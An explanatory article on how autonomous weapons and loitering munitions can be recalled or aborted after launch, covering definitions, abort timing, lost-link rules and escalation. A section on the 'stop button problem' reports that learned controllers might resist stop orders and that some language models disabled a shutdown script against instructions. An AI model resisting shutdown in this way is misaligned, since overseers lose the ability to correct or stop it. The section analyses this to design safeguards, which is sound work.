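# Recalling and aborting autonomous weapons, and how machine speed could escalate armed conflict

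## What recall, abort and machine speed mean

Nobody can stop a bullet once it has been fired, but a commander can still order a crewed bomber home by radio hours after take-off, and the crew can land with the bombs on board. A loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target to dive on, may resemble either. Whether anyone can call off its attack depends on its design and, to some extent, on how its owners use it.

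Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects radar transmitters and attacks them without an operator choosing each target. With earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, an operator flew the drone most of the way and gave up control only at the final dive. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under human supervision, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes all three, along with Russia's V2U, which can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator and no radio contact. It is unclear how autonomous the V2U is. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, judges that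 nobody has yet fielded full autonomy on board a drone and that Russia has come closest, but it also calls the V2U "fully autonomous".

Armed forces have long had to consider how to stop a weapon in flight. Autonomous weapons raise the problem again because they select targets after a person has released them, often faster than that person can follow.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023). It applies the term to any weapon system that "can select and engage targets" after someone has activated it, with no need for an operator to step in again. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Paul Scharre, who led the team that drafted the original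 2012 version, considers the definition of a specific target group the new version's most significant clarification (Scharre, 2023, annotated text in *NOTEWORTHY*). A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as such a group, but the set of all tanks of a certain model does not. A drone sent to destroy any tank of that model in a valley is therefore autonomous, even if an officer chose the valley carefully.

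This definition leaves some cases unclear. In a hypothetical case from Just Security's article, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The officer approved the formation as a target, but the drones would now be searching for single vehicles, some of which may never have belonged to it. The directive leaves open whether the swarm is still semi-autonomous at that point.

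The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the working draft of a UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems. It describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks".

The UN draft differs most clearly from the American directive on supervision. The directive expressly counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. These weapons act without waiting for a person's approval, though a person can override them. The UN draft does not mention them in its characterisation, so whether it covers a weapon with an attentive operator and a stop button depends on how one reads "intervention". The draft also adds identification to the list of tasks, so a weapon that needs a person to confirm what an object is, but does the rest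 alone, might fall outside the UN wording and still meet the American one. The directive excludes mines and cyber capabilities from its scope, while the UN experts have postponed the question of exclusions. Under both texts, a weapon is no less autonomous because an operator set the target's parameters in advance.

Neither wording is final. The UN text is provisional until the experts agree on all of it, and their talks ended in November 2026 with no mandate to negotiate a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*). In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

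### Human in, on and out of the loop

People also sort weapons by the human's place in a "loop", the repeated cycle of finding and attacking targets. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, an attack proceeds unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches these labels to the directive's semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

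One weapon can move between the labels in a moment. US Navy ships have carried the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun for close defence, since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly. If more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode and the gun engages them by itself. The example comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025). Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, would like to drop the loop vocabulary altogether because he thinks it suggests a continuous oversight that even ordinary guided weapons lack. He describes a future air-to-air missile for use where radio contact is impossible. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and only then does its seeker switch on and pick out a target with a vision algorithm. People have exercised judgement twice, but nobody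 can overrule the missile after launch.

A weapon can have a human in the loop even if no one can stop it after launch. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, because an operator selected its target, but that operator may have no way to call it back. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens. According to Just Security, however, each drone could adjust its path and complete the attack after losing the pilot's signal. Operators might therefore have been unable to stop a drone during the last stretch of its flight.

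The directive's definition of supervised weapons requires that operators be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a stop command takes effect even a second too late to prevent that damage, the human is only nominally on the loop.

### Recall, abort and stopping without an order

"Calling off" an attack can mean several different things, and they make different demands on the equipment.

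| Term | Who or what acts | What happens to the weapon | Is a link needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | A commander or operator | It breaks off and comes back, or returns to a waiting state, ready for use again | Yes |
| Abort | A commander or operator | Its attack ends by any means, including a diversion or its destruction | Yes, unless the launching side shoots it down |
| Retargeting | An operator, or the weapon's own software | It attacks something else | Yes for an operator's order, no for software |
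| Self-destruct | A built-in mechanism, usually a timer | It blows itself up | No |
| Self-deactivation | A built-in mechanism, usually a timer or a battery that runs down | It becomes harmless but stays in one piece | No |

Recall is the most demanding of these because the weapon needs a working radio, enough fuel, and a way to land or keep circling. Aborting requires less. An operator who steers a missile into an empty field has aborted the attack, although the missile is lost. Ordering the missile to blow up is also an abort, because a person decided on it, whereas self-destruction in the sense used here happens without any order. A self-destruct timer limits how long a stray weapon stays dangerous, but a timer set for an hour won't prevent a wrong attack in the tenth minute.

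Lost-link behaviour is what an uncrewed system is programmed to do when it loses contact with its operator. It may fly home, circle, or carry on with the attack. A drone that flies home under such a rule has not been recalled, because no operator ordered it back.

### The engagement cycle

An engagement is a sequence of steps that ends in an attack. CNAS (2021), the Center for a New American Security, gives the two military names for it, the "detect-to-engage" sequence and the "kill chain". A radar-hunting loitering munition goes through it roughly as follows:

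1. **Detect.** A sensor on the drone picks up a radar signal.
2. **Identify.** Software compares the signal with stored examples and classes it as an enemy air-defence radar.
3. **Decide.** The radar lies inside the permitted area and matches the permitted type, so the software commits to an attack. In a weapon with a human in the loop, the drone would wait for approval at this step.
4. **Attack.** The drone dives.
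5. **Assess.** Another sensor, or a person, checks whether the radar has stopped transmitting. If it has not, the cycle starts again.

When a ship's crew fires a guided missile at a vessel they have already found, they complete the first three steps before launch. The person who launches the loitering munition does so before all five steps, knowing the area and the type of target but not which object it will hit, or when. Much of the information that would lead someone to decide against the strike becomes available only after launch, so the chance to abort matters more than it does for the ship's missile.

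That chance ends at the point of no return, the last moment when an abort order can still prevent the strike. The time to intervene runs from the supervisor's first useful information about an engagement to that moment. Suppose the drone detects a radar 31 minutes into its flight, reports it at once, and 20 seconds later is too low to pull out of its dive. The time to intervene is 20 seconds, even though the drone has been flying for over half an hour. Any radio delay and the time the supervisor needs to understand the report and react come out of those 20 seconds.

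### Three kinds of speed

People arguing about "machine speed" often conflate a weapon's travel speed, the speed of a single decision and the tempo of a campaign. Decision speed is how quickly a person or program goes from detecting an object to committing to attack it. Tempo is the number of engagements a force can begin and finish in a day or a week.

A weapon's flight speed, the speed of its decisions and the tempo of attacks can vary independently. A long-range ballistic missile crosses a continent in about half an hour, but planners may have fixed its target years before. Phalanx in automatic mode decides very quickly, but only about objects closing on one ship. Russia's campaign against Ukrainian cities has a high tempo but relies mostly on slow weapons. CSIS puts it at about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025, or some 170 a day, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles.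 A Shahed has a propeller and flies at about the speed of a light aircraft, usually to coordinates that someone chose before launch, so there is hardly any decision on board to speed up.

Each kind of speed also reduces a supervisor's time in a different way. A faster weapon reaches the point of no return sooner after launch. Faster decisions give the supervisor less warning of what the weapon is about to hit. A higher tempo can overwhelm the supervisor even if each engagement lasts as long as before. For example, if ten drones like the one above report a radar within the same 20 seconds, one person has two seconds for each.

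CSIS's paper is mostly about tempo. It predicts that human operators will be unable to keep up with the data and decisions in mass drone warfare, and that software will take over assigning targets. It recommends that the Pentagon count such software as an autonomous weapon in its own right. The recommendation has some merit, because an operator who aborts one drone has not stopped the program from sending another. But the evidence from Ukraine is mixed. By the paper's own figures, drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, yet a typical mission still takes three to six people for one drone that hits a target, including a commander who decides whether to engage. So far, human approval has been compatible with a very high tempo, but it has required many people.

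### Escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or extent of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Types of escalation differ by what the people in command intended.

Escalation is deliberate when those responsible know they are crossing a line. Germany, for example, resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917 knowing that this would probably bring the United States into the war.

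Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not realize that its adversary will see the act as crossing a line. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces in Korea crossed the 38th parallel and advanced towards the Chinese border. Washington intended the advance but did not expect it to lead to war with China. Beijing had passed on a warning through India's ambassador, but American officials discounted it, and China sent in its army.

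Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody in command intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken attack. On the night of 24 August 1940, German bomber crews, apparently off course, bombed central London against standing orders. British aircraft raided Berlin the following night, and two weeks later the Luftwaffe began its mass bombing of London.

The power to abort helps more against accidents than against misjudging what an adversary will tolerate. If an autonomous weapon turns towards a passenger ferry, a supervisor who notices has a clear reason to stop it. But if the weapon attacks exactly the kind of radar its commander intended, and the adversary relies on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack, the engagement looks like a success to the supervisor, who sees a reason to stop it only when the adversary reacts. Speed may also affect leaders before anyone has fired. A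 confrontation has crisis stability when neither side gains by attacking first out of fear of being attacked, and that fear may grow when warning is short and weapons are hard to call back.

Any autonomous weapon raises two questions. Can someone still stop it after launch, with an order that takes effect before the point of no return? And what happens to the conflict if events move too fast for that person to intervene?

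## How a weapon is stopped after launch

For an abort to work, someone has to notice a reason to stop, and an order has to reach the weapon in a form its software accepts. The weapon then has to break off its attack and end up somewhere it does no harm. Any of these steps can fail, and some of the worst failures have little to do with the weapon.

### From a reason to stop to a safe end

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two anti-aircraft missiles within about a minute at two US Navy jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. Its crew had mistaken the jets for enemy missiles. One missile downed a jet, whose crew ejected in time, and the other missed by one or two plane-lengths. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that after a call of "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice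 circuit, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes.

Neither missile seems to have malfunctioned. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and the sailors on watch did not know their system for recognising friendly aircraft had broken down. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, which roughly means nobody challenged the mistake hard enough.

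Much of what the supervisor of an autonomous weapon knows comes from the weapon itself. If its software labels a bus as a missile launcher and transmits only the label, the supervisor has no reason to stop the attack. Live video helps, unless cloud or a weak signal spoils the picture.

Once someone decides to stop the attack, the order has to travel by radio, satellite or wire, and the weapon has to check that it is genuine so that an enemy can't call off the attack. AeroVironment's data sheet, *Switchblade 300 Block 20 Precision Loitering Munition*, lists a link that hops between frequencies and supports AES-256, a standard form of encryption. Strict checks also reject some genuine orders, for instance when a message arrives damaged or the sender and the weapon hold different keys.

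A genuine order to abort can also be a mistake, and such mistakes will happen more often if a weapon is easier to stop. On 22 June 2017 the US Missile Defense Agency tested an SM-3 interceptor against a practice missile. CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017) reports that a sailor mistakenly labelled the target as friendly, which triggered the interceptor's self-destruct sequence. The abort function worked as designed, but in a real attack the incoming missile would have got through.

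The weapon's software has to be able to receive an abort order throughout the flight, including the final dive, and the order has to override whatever the guidance program is doing. It also helps if the weapon acknowledges the order, because otherwise the operator can't tell whether to repeat it or start warning people near the target.

An aborted weapon still has to come down somewhere. If it cannot fly home, sending it back to loiter only delays this, because its battery or fuel will run out. Diverting or ditching it requires empty ground or water within reach. A disarmed munition still falls at speed and leaves explosive for somebody to find, and one that self-destructs scatters fragments over whatever is below.

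In American doctrine for close air support, meaning air strikes near friendly troops, people have to settle much of this in advance. An older edition of *JP 3-09.3* covers "post launch abort", the diversion of a guided weapon that an aircraft has already released. The ground commander must approve beforehand where a diverted weapon may land. The controller on the ground tells the aircrew where that point is and when to use it, and the crew reads the instructions back. The crew may not use the procedure unless the controller expressly approves it, because "silence is not consent". The abort order consists of the aircraft's call sign and the word "Abort!"

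The doctrine calls for planning the procedure in advance because these weapons typically fly for less than 30 seconds. Even with that planning, it describes the procedure as a last resort and advises against offering it to decision makers as a way of reducing harm to civilians, since a bomb deliberately diverted from its target still lands somewhere.

### The last 350 metres

A simple calculation shows how late an abort can come. Suppose a munition dives at its target from 1,000 m away at a steady 50 m/s, so that impact is 20 seconds off. The link adds 1 second of delay in total, the operator needs 3 seconds to react, and the munition needs 3 seconds to turn far enough away:

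1 s + 3 s + 3 s = 7 s, and 7 s × 50 m/s = 350 m

The point of no return is therefore 7 seconds, or 350 m, before impact, so the operator has to notice a problem in the first 13 seconds of the 20-second dive. If a civilian car turns into the street while the munition is still 400 m away, the operator has barely enough time to save it. If the car appears when the munition is 300 m away, the munition will hit even if the operator sees the car and presses the button.

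The time needed to stop the munition depends on when one starts counting. The 7 seconds run from the moment a reason to stop appears. An operator who has already decided to stop it can send the order as late as 4 seconds before impact, or 200 m away. The munition itself needs 3 seconds, or 150 m, after it receives the order. A manufacturer could truthfully quote 3 seconds even though its customers need 7. Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* describes a "wave-off" feature on the company's Switchblade munitions that lets an operator cancel an attack "within seconds of impact". That description is the closest to a published point of no return for any of the weapons compared below, but it gives neither the number of seconds nor the moment they are counted from.

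The 50 m/s is realistic. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025) gives a sprint speed of 185 km/h, or about 51 m/s, which would put the point of no return at 360 m. *Mini HARPY* (2025), a brochure from the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries, lists 200 knots, or about 103 m/s. If the munition dived at that speed with the same delays, its point of no return would be 720 m out, and a dive from 1,000 m would leave the operator less than 3 seconds to spot a problem.

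The time needed for the turn also varies. Under a constant sideways acceleration *a*, a weapon moves off its original line by ½*at*² in *t* seconds. At 1 *g* (9.8 m/s²), it moves about 44 m in three seconds. That may be enough for a small warhead but is far too little for a large one. A Just Security article on diverting munitions in flight compares a 2,000-pound guided bomb with a Hellfire, a missile whose warhead often weighs under 20 pounds. The bomb has to move much further to spare the same bystanders, and it is less agile because it has only gravity and a tail kit to steer with.

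### What different designs allow

A person who fires a fire-and-forget missile usually cannot stop it after launch. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work, traces such weapons back to the Second World War and includes laser-guided ones among them, but these are the main exception to that limit. They steer towards a spot of laser light that an aircraft or a soldier holds on the target, so moving the spot redirects the weapon. Aircrews call this a "shift cold". It needs no abort message because the weapon keeps homing on the spot.

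A shift cold has to happen during the weapon's flight, which Just Security puts at under 30 seconds to over a minute. In that time someone needs clear live video, some idea of the target's value and of who is near the new impact point, and the authority to decide. Bombs guided by GPS or inertial sensors usually can't be shifted, because the crew programs their impact point before release. In the sample radio calls in *JP 3-09.3*, a Hellfire flies for 14 seconds and a bomb for 24. If the 7 seconds in the worked example applied to that Hellfire, nobody could stop it after the halfway point.

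People have much longer to stop a cruise missile. The US Navy's Tomahawk has carried a two-way satellite link since 2004. Operators can switch it in flight to any of 15 stored targets or to new GPS coordinates, or have it loiter over an area, according to *Tomahawk* (2025) by NAVAIR, the command that buys the Navy's aircraft and missiles. The U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021) gives a range of 1,600 km, which takes around two hours to fly at high subsonic speed. A Tomahawk cannot land, so an officer who calls one off has to choose somewhere else for it to come down.

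The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, an earlier member of the same family that the Navy fielded in the early 1980s, was far harder to control. It flew towards a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, began searching with its own radar. It had a long range and a long flight, but operators couldn't recall it because it had no link. CNAS notes that the Navy never used it in combat and has since retired it.

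Loitering munitions vary more than any other class in how they can be stopped after launch. An operator can wave off a Switchblade 600 during its attack and then commit it again, so in the best case the abort is also a recall. The current model also carries software that detects and classifies targets by itself. In earlier descriptions, the operator gives up control at the final dive, which seems to conflict with being able to cancel the attack seconds before impact. Both accounts can be true if the drone steers itself in the dive but still accepts a wave-off.

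IAI's *HAROP* (2025) describes a weapon that can search for nine hours under remote human control and "may be aborted if required". An older report, FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD*, says that a satellite link let the operator select targets throughout the flight. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) describes a related radar-hunting weapon as "fully autonomous and independent" and "fire and forget", and mentions no abort function. The omission doesn't prove that HARPY lacks one, but it suggests that IAI doesn't expect buyers of an anti-radar weapon to ask for it. IAI's product page adds that crews can launch HARPY without knowing where its target is. Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a vendor's page, gives missions of up to nine hours, which is long enough for the situation on the ground to change with nobody able, or at least expected, to intervene.

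The Mini HARPY combines the two, and its brochure lists "abort and re-attack". Another IAI page, for what appears to be the same 50 kg munition, lists human control and fully autonomous operation as options. Two of these munitions that look identical from outside may therefore differ in whether anyone can stop them, and a photograph of the wreckage would not show whether the weapon could have been stopped.

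Torpedoes are hard to stop by radio because seawater blocks most radio signals. Many heavy torpedoes fired from submarines trail a thin wire, through which the crew can steer or shut down the weapon until the wire breaks or they cut it. Torpedoes dropped from aircraft generally have no wire. One of these, the American "Fido" of 1943, homed in on the noise of a submarine. CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was a mine anchored in deep water that released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. According to CNAS, its designers limited the danger in other ways: it did not target surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. Such limits on where a weapon operates and what it can attack partly make up for being unable to stop it.

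| Weapon | Speed | Flight time or range | Link after launch | What an operator can still do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellfire, laser-guided | Not listed | 14 s in a sample attack | Laser spot | Steer it away, early in the flight | *JP 3-09.3*, Just Security |
| Tomahawk Block IV and V | High subsonic | 1,600 km | Two-way satellite | Redirect it or make it loiter | NAVAIR, U.S. Navy |
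| Switchblade 600 Block 2 | 113 km/h loitering, 185 km/h sprinting | Over 50 min, over 60 km | Radio | Wave it off and commit it again | AeroVironment |
| HAROP | Not listed | 9 h | Satellite, in an older version | Abort | IAI, FlightGlobal |
| Mini HARPY | 370 km/h | 1 h, 100 km | Not listed | Abort and attack again | IAI |
| HARPY | Not listed | Up to 9 h | None listed | Nothing listed | IAI, Palladyne AI |
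| CAPTOR's torpedo | Not listed | Not listed | None listed | Nothing listed | CNAS |

### What an abort function costs

The American military once gave up a weapon over this problem before fielding it. In the 1990s it developed LOCAAS, a small munition meant to hunt for mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of targets. CNAS reports that the weapon passed its tests, but that Pentagon leaders worried it might attack the wrong objects, especially as the search grew longer or wider. A data link would have let operators step in, but it would also have added cost and "new operational vulnerabilities".

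Price is the weaker half of that argument. *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, quotes a Navy official saying that the version with the satellite link would cost taxpayers half as much as the Tomahawk then in service. The saving must have come from elsewhere in the design, but evidently a missile can have a link and still be affordable. The radio is a small part of the cost of a missile that is now priced at about $3.64 million. On a cheap expendable drone, it makes up a larger share of both the price and the weight. A Switchblade 600 can carry 3.17 kg of payload, so every extra 100 g of equipment equals about 3 percent of that. But a drone that already sends video to its operator has most of the equipment needed for a stop command, so adding one is mostly a matter of software.

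Radio emissions are harder to work around. A weapon has to transmit to show its supervisor a reason to stop, which reveals its presence to anyone listening. A munition that only receives can stay silent and still obey an abort order, but its supervisor has to learn of the reason to stop from another source, such as a second drone or a soldier who can see the target.

An opponent would want to block or imitate any channel that lets the owner stop a weapon. An intruder could waste a munition through a channel that carries only a stop order, but could in principle do much more harm through one that also accepts new targets, like the Tomahawk's. Such a channel therefore needs far stronger protection. This is a reason to keep the two functions on separate channels, although doing so requires more equipment.

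Most of these drawbacks come from the communications link, not from the ability to stop the weapon. They are a weak reason to leave out an abort function if the weapon already needs a link to find its target or report back. The case for leaving it out is stronger for weapons like the HARPY, which work because they need no contact with anyone.

### Stopping a swarm

Work's CNAS paper argues against a general requirement for human supervision, using the example of the CBU-105, a dispenser that glides over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions called skeets. Each skeet finds and attacks an armoured vehicle by itself within seconds. Work points out that an air force would need 40 operators to watch every skeet and permit or abort its attack. He adds that the requirement might push commanders back to unguided weapons, which could do more harm to bystanders.

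The arithmetic is right if people have to judge each skeet separately. It is a less persuasive argument against being able to call off the whole attack, because one person could do that with one order, provided the skeets had receivers. But that person can't look at 40 pictures in a few seconds and abort only the three munitions heading for the wrong vehicles. The supervisor of a swarm therefore tends to face all-or-nothing decisions, and someone who sees 37 good attacks and three bad ones may well hesitate to cancel them all.

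The order also has to reach every munition in the swarm. Suppose each of 40 munitions has a 99 percent chance of receiving and obeying it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent, so about a third of the time at least one carries on. To give a 99 percent chance of stopping the whole swarm, each munition would have to fail less than once in about 4,000 tries. Real failures are often not independent, because jamming or a software fault may affect all 40 munitions at once. This makes it more likely than the calculation suggests that either all of them stop or none do.

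The members will also be at different stages. If ten munitions like the one in the worked example are evenly spaced in their dives, three or four will already be within their last 7 seconds when a reason to stop appears.

CNAS expects future munitions to share target information and coordinate their strikes after launch, partly to make up for losses to enemy defences. Their software might treat an aborted munition as if it had been shot down, and pass its target to a neighbour. An abort order to a swarm therefore has to cancel the target as well as stop the munition assigned to it. If 39 munitions acknowledge the order and one doesn't, the operator has to judge whether that one has crashed or is still on its way.

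### Would a learned system obey?

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, doubt that weapons systems that learn their behaviour from data will treat a stop order as binding. They describe a "stop button problem", in which an AI system resists shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its mission. In their scenario, a confrontation calms down and commanders try to recall a unit whose objective is to "defend at all costs". The system treats the recall as contradicting that objective and keeps operating.

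A weapon trained to hit its target may learn to ignore a stop order, even if it has no will to survive. The idea goes back to *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues on how to build AI systems that accept correction. Suppose engineers train a munition's controller by trial and error, with a score of 1 for a hit and 0 for anything else, and a stop order arrives when the chance of a hit is 80 percent. Carrying on has an expected score of 0.8, compared with 0 for obeying. Training that only raises the score will therefore favour carrying on, if the controller has any way to do so.

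Designers could award points for obeying, but any amount has a drawback. If obeying earns less than 0.8, the problem remains. If it earns more, the controller scores best by getting itself stopped, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. If the reward matched exactly in every situation, the controller would score the same whether or not the button worked.

Colijn and Podar support the concern with argument and a scenario, not with tests on weapons. They overstate it when they write that AI "resists shutdown", as if this were true of AI in general. Their argument applies to software that can affect whether a stop order takes effect and whose training gave it an incentive to interfere. A network that only sorts camera images into "tank" and "not tank" meets neither condition. An ordinary autopilot controls the flight but turns away when told to. The concern is stronger for software that plans whole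 missions or directs a group of drones.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that some general-purpose language models working on simple computer tasks sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut them down, in some cases even after being explicitly told to allow it. If a munition's learned flight controller was trained on few stop orders, it seems more likely to carry one out badly than to block it.

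A good way to address the stop button problem is to keep the abort out of the learned software. A small separate receiver, with its own power supply, checks the order and then cuts the circuit that arms the warhead. It can also transfer control from the learned software to a simple fixed program that turns the weapon aside. No wire runs from the learned software to the receiver, so the software's objectives can't affect the abort. Test rockets carry a similar device so that a safety officer can destroy one that strays, but as far as is publicly known, the nuclear powers leave such devices off the missiles they keep ready for war. A separate circuit is also much easier to test than a neural network because it has only a few states and engineers can try all of them.

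The reply is convincing on disobedience, provided the separation is real. A shared antenna, battery or steering motor can undo that separation unnoticed. Separation does much less to prevent the other ways an abort can fail. The supervisor may still depend on the learned software for the reason to stop, and a perfect switch does not help if the screen shows a bus as a missile launcher. Cutting the arming circuit does not remove the weapon's momentum. A disarmed Switchblade 600, at 16 kg and 51 m/s, hits with about as much energy as a small car moving at 20 km/h. The switch also does not stop a targeting program elsewhere from sending another munition. Finally, a separate receiver still needs a working link to get the abort command, and the link is often the first thing an enemy attacks.

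## What a weapon does when contact is lost

Radio jamming is one of the main reasons to make a weapon autonomous, and it also blocks the order that would stop one. Both armies in Ukraine broadcast noise on the frequencies that drones use. A drone that depends on its pilot until impact then crashes or misses, so engineers have put software on board to do the last part of the pilot's work. The software lets the drone attack despite the jamming, but the jamming still blocks both a stop order and the video that would give someone a reason to send one.

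A weapon that loses contact follows a rule that somebody wrote before launch. Its software usually can't tell why contact was lost. The enemy may be jamming the signal, a hill may be blocking it, the operator may be dead, or the drone's own side may be causing the interference. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, cites the commander of Ukraine's drone forces on how often Ukrainian jammers disrupt Ukrainian drones. When the channel is jammed, the drone can't distinguish an operator who is content with the attack from one who is trying to abort it.

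Designers can choose what a weapon does when it loses contact. If it carries on until it receives a stop order, jamming prevents its operators from calling off the attack. If it needs a regular signal to carry on, jamming stops the attack, which is what the enemy wants. A radio that is harder to jam loses contact less often, but designers still have to choose what the weapon does when that happens.

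### Lost-link behaviours

Most lost-link rules are versions or combinations of six behaviours.

| Behaviour | If contact returns within a minute | If contact never returns | If the situation has changed since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | The attack may already have happened | The mission goes ahead | The weapon attacks anyway |
| Continue only against an approved target | The approved attack may already have happened | One strike, on something a person chose | Depends on how old the approval is |
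| Loiter | Costs a little fuel | Fuel runs out and another rule has to take over | Leaves time for a stop order to arrive |
| Return | Wastes part of the flight | Saves the weapon, if it can navigate and land | Spares people near the target |
| Land | Usually loses the weapon | Loses it, perhaps to the enemy | No attack, but live explosive on the ground |
| Self-destruct | Loses the weapon for nothing | Keeps it from straying or being captured | No attack, but fragments fall on whoever is below |

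Continuing the mission after losing contact suits an attacker in heavy jamming, but it is the worst rule if circumstances have changed. If a force launched a radar-hunting munition with nine hours' endurance, like the HARPY, two hours before a ceasefire, it could still attack a radar seven hours into the truce. The other side would have no way of knowing that nobody had ordered the attack. Commanders who know when a truce starts can avoid this by launching nothing that could still be in the air then, but they have no such warning of a family walking into the target area.

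A weapon that can strike only a target a person has approved doesn't search for targets, so it can't pick one that nobody had in mind. Developers of Russia's Tyuvik attack drone say that an operator picks the target and the drone can then strike it without a link, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. But an approval can become outdated before the weapon strikes. If a pilot approves a strike on a tank when the drone is 1 km away and flying at 50 m/s, the pilot's view of the street is 20 seconds old at impact. If the approval is 20 minutes old, the tank may have moved and anyone could be standing next to it. An expiry time on approvals would help, perhaps 30 seconds for a vehicle in a town and much longer for a bunker.

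Loitering only postpones the problem. The original Switchblade 600 can fly for a little over 40 minutes, so one that loses contact after 25 minutes can wait about 15 more for the signal to return. After that it comes down wherever it is, unless its designers have added a second rule for when time runs out. During a shaky truce, an armed drone circling over the other side's positions may also look like the start of an attack.

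Many cheap drones can't return when they lose contact. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) gives the Molniya, a Russian attack drone made of plywood and simple parts, a declared range of up to 40 km, but beyond about 20 km it doesn't have the power to get back. A returning drone also needs to navigate, and jammers often attack satellite navigation as well as the control link. Cameras can partly replace satellite navigation. The CSIS study describes a Ukrainian company, ZIR System, whose drone flew a three-mile test course and came back to its starting point without GPS. If an armed drone does return, someone has to deal with its live warhead.

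A drone that lands or destroys itself when it loses contact is easy to defend against, because any jammer that breaks the link for long enough brings it down. Enemy engineers may also recover and study a drone that lands intact. According to Euromaidan Press, the autonomous version of the Molniya carries a separate circuit that blows the drone up if someone opens its top cover.

Designers can combine these behaviours and vary them over the flight. A drone that loses contact on the way out might loiter for two minutes, then turn back. If it loses contact in the last few seconds of an attack, it might carry on, because turning away could put the warhead somewhere worse.

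### When the signal comes back

Suppose a munition loses its link, follows a cautious rule by giving up its permission to attack, and circles for half a minute before an unsteady signal returns. The simplest software would restore all its permissions at once. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that this is dangerous, because an enemy who can disrupt the signal can then also influence when the weapon is allowed to fire.

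Oktenli proposes a rule for what he calls the permission state, the set of actions the software may carry out without fresh human input: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The weapon loses a permission as soon as one required condition fails, whether the link, its position fix or a clear view of the target. It regains the permission only if good evidence persists for some time, an independent source confirms it, an operator approves again, or some combination of these happens. One clean camera frame after thirty seconds of corrupted ones should not be enough to restore it.

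Engineers call this kind of asymmetry hysteresis. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 doesn't keep switching it on and off around 20. Without hysteresis, a weapon with a signal near the threshold keeps gaining and losing permission to attack, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping".

Oktenli turns the rule into four requirements. Designers must list the evidence that each action needs, so that navigating may need less than tracking a target, and tracking less than attacking it. They must write separate conditions for losing and regaining each permission. They must tie a regained permission to the evidence behind it, so that the permission lapses if, for example, the weapon starts tracking a different object. Testers must try to make the recovery step fail, for instance with pulsed jamming, and plot what the weapon is allowed to do at every moment. He sets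 no universal waiting time, because a short-range defence facing a mass attack can't wait as long as a munition circling near civilians.

He raises the objection that an enemy would jam continuously to create a sanctuary from attack. He replies that leaving full permission in place under jamming "converts uncertainty into permission", and that a weapon should lose only the permissions that depend on evidence it no longer has. It could still navigate, watch a target or relay data, and might still attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors gave consistent readings.

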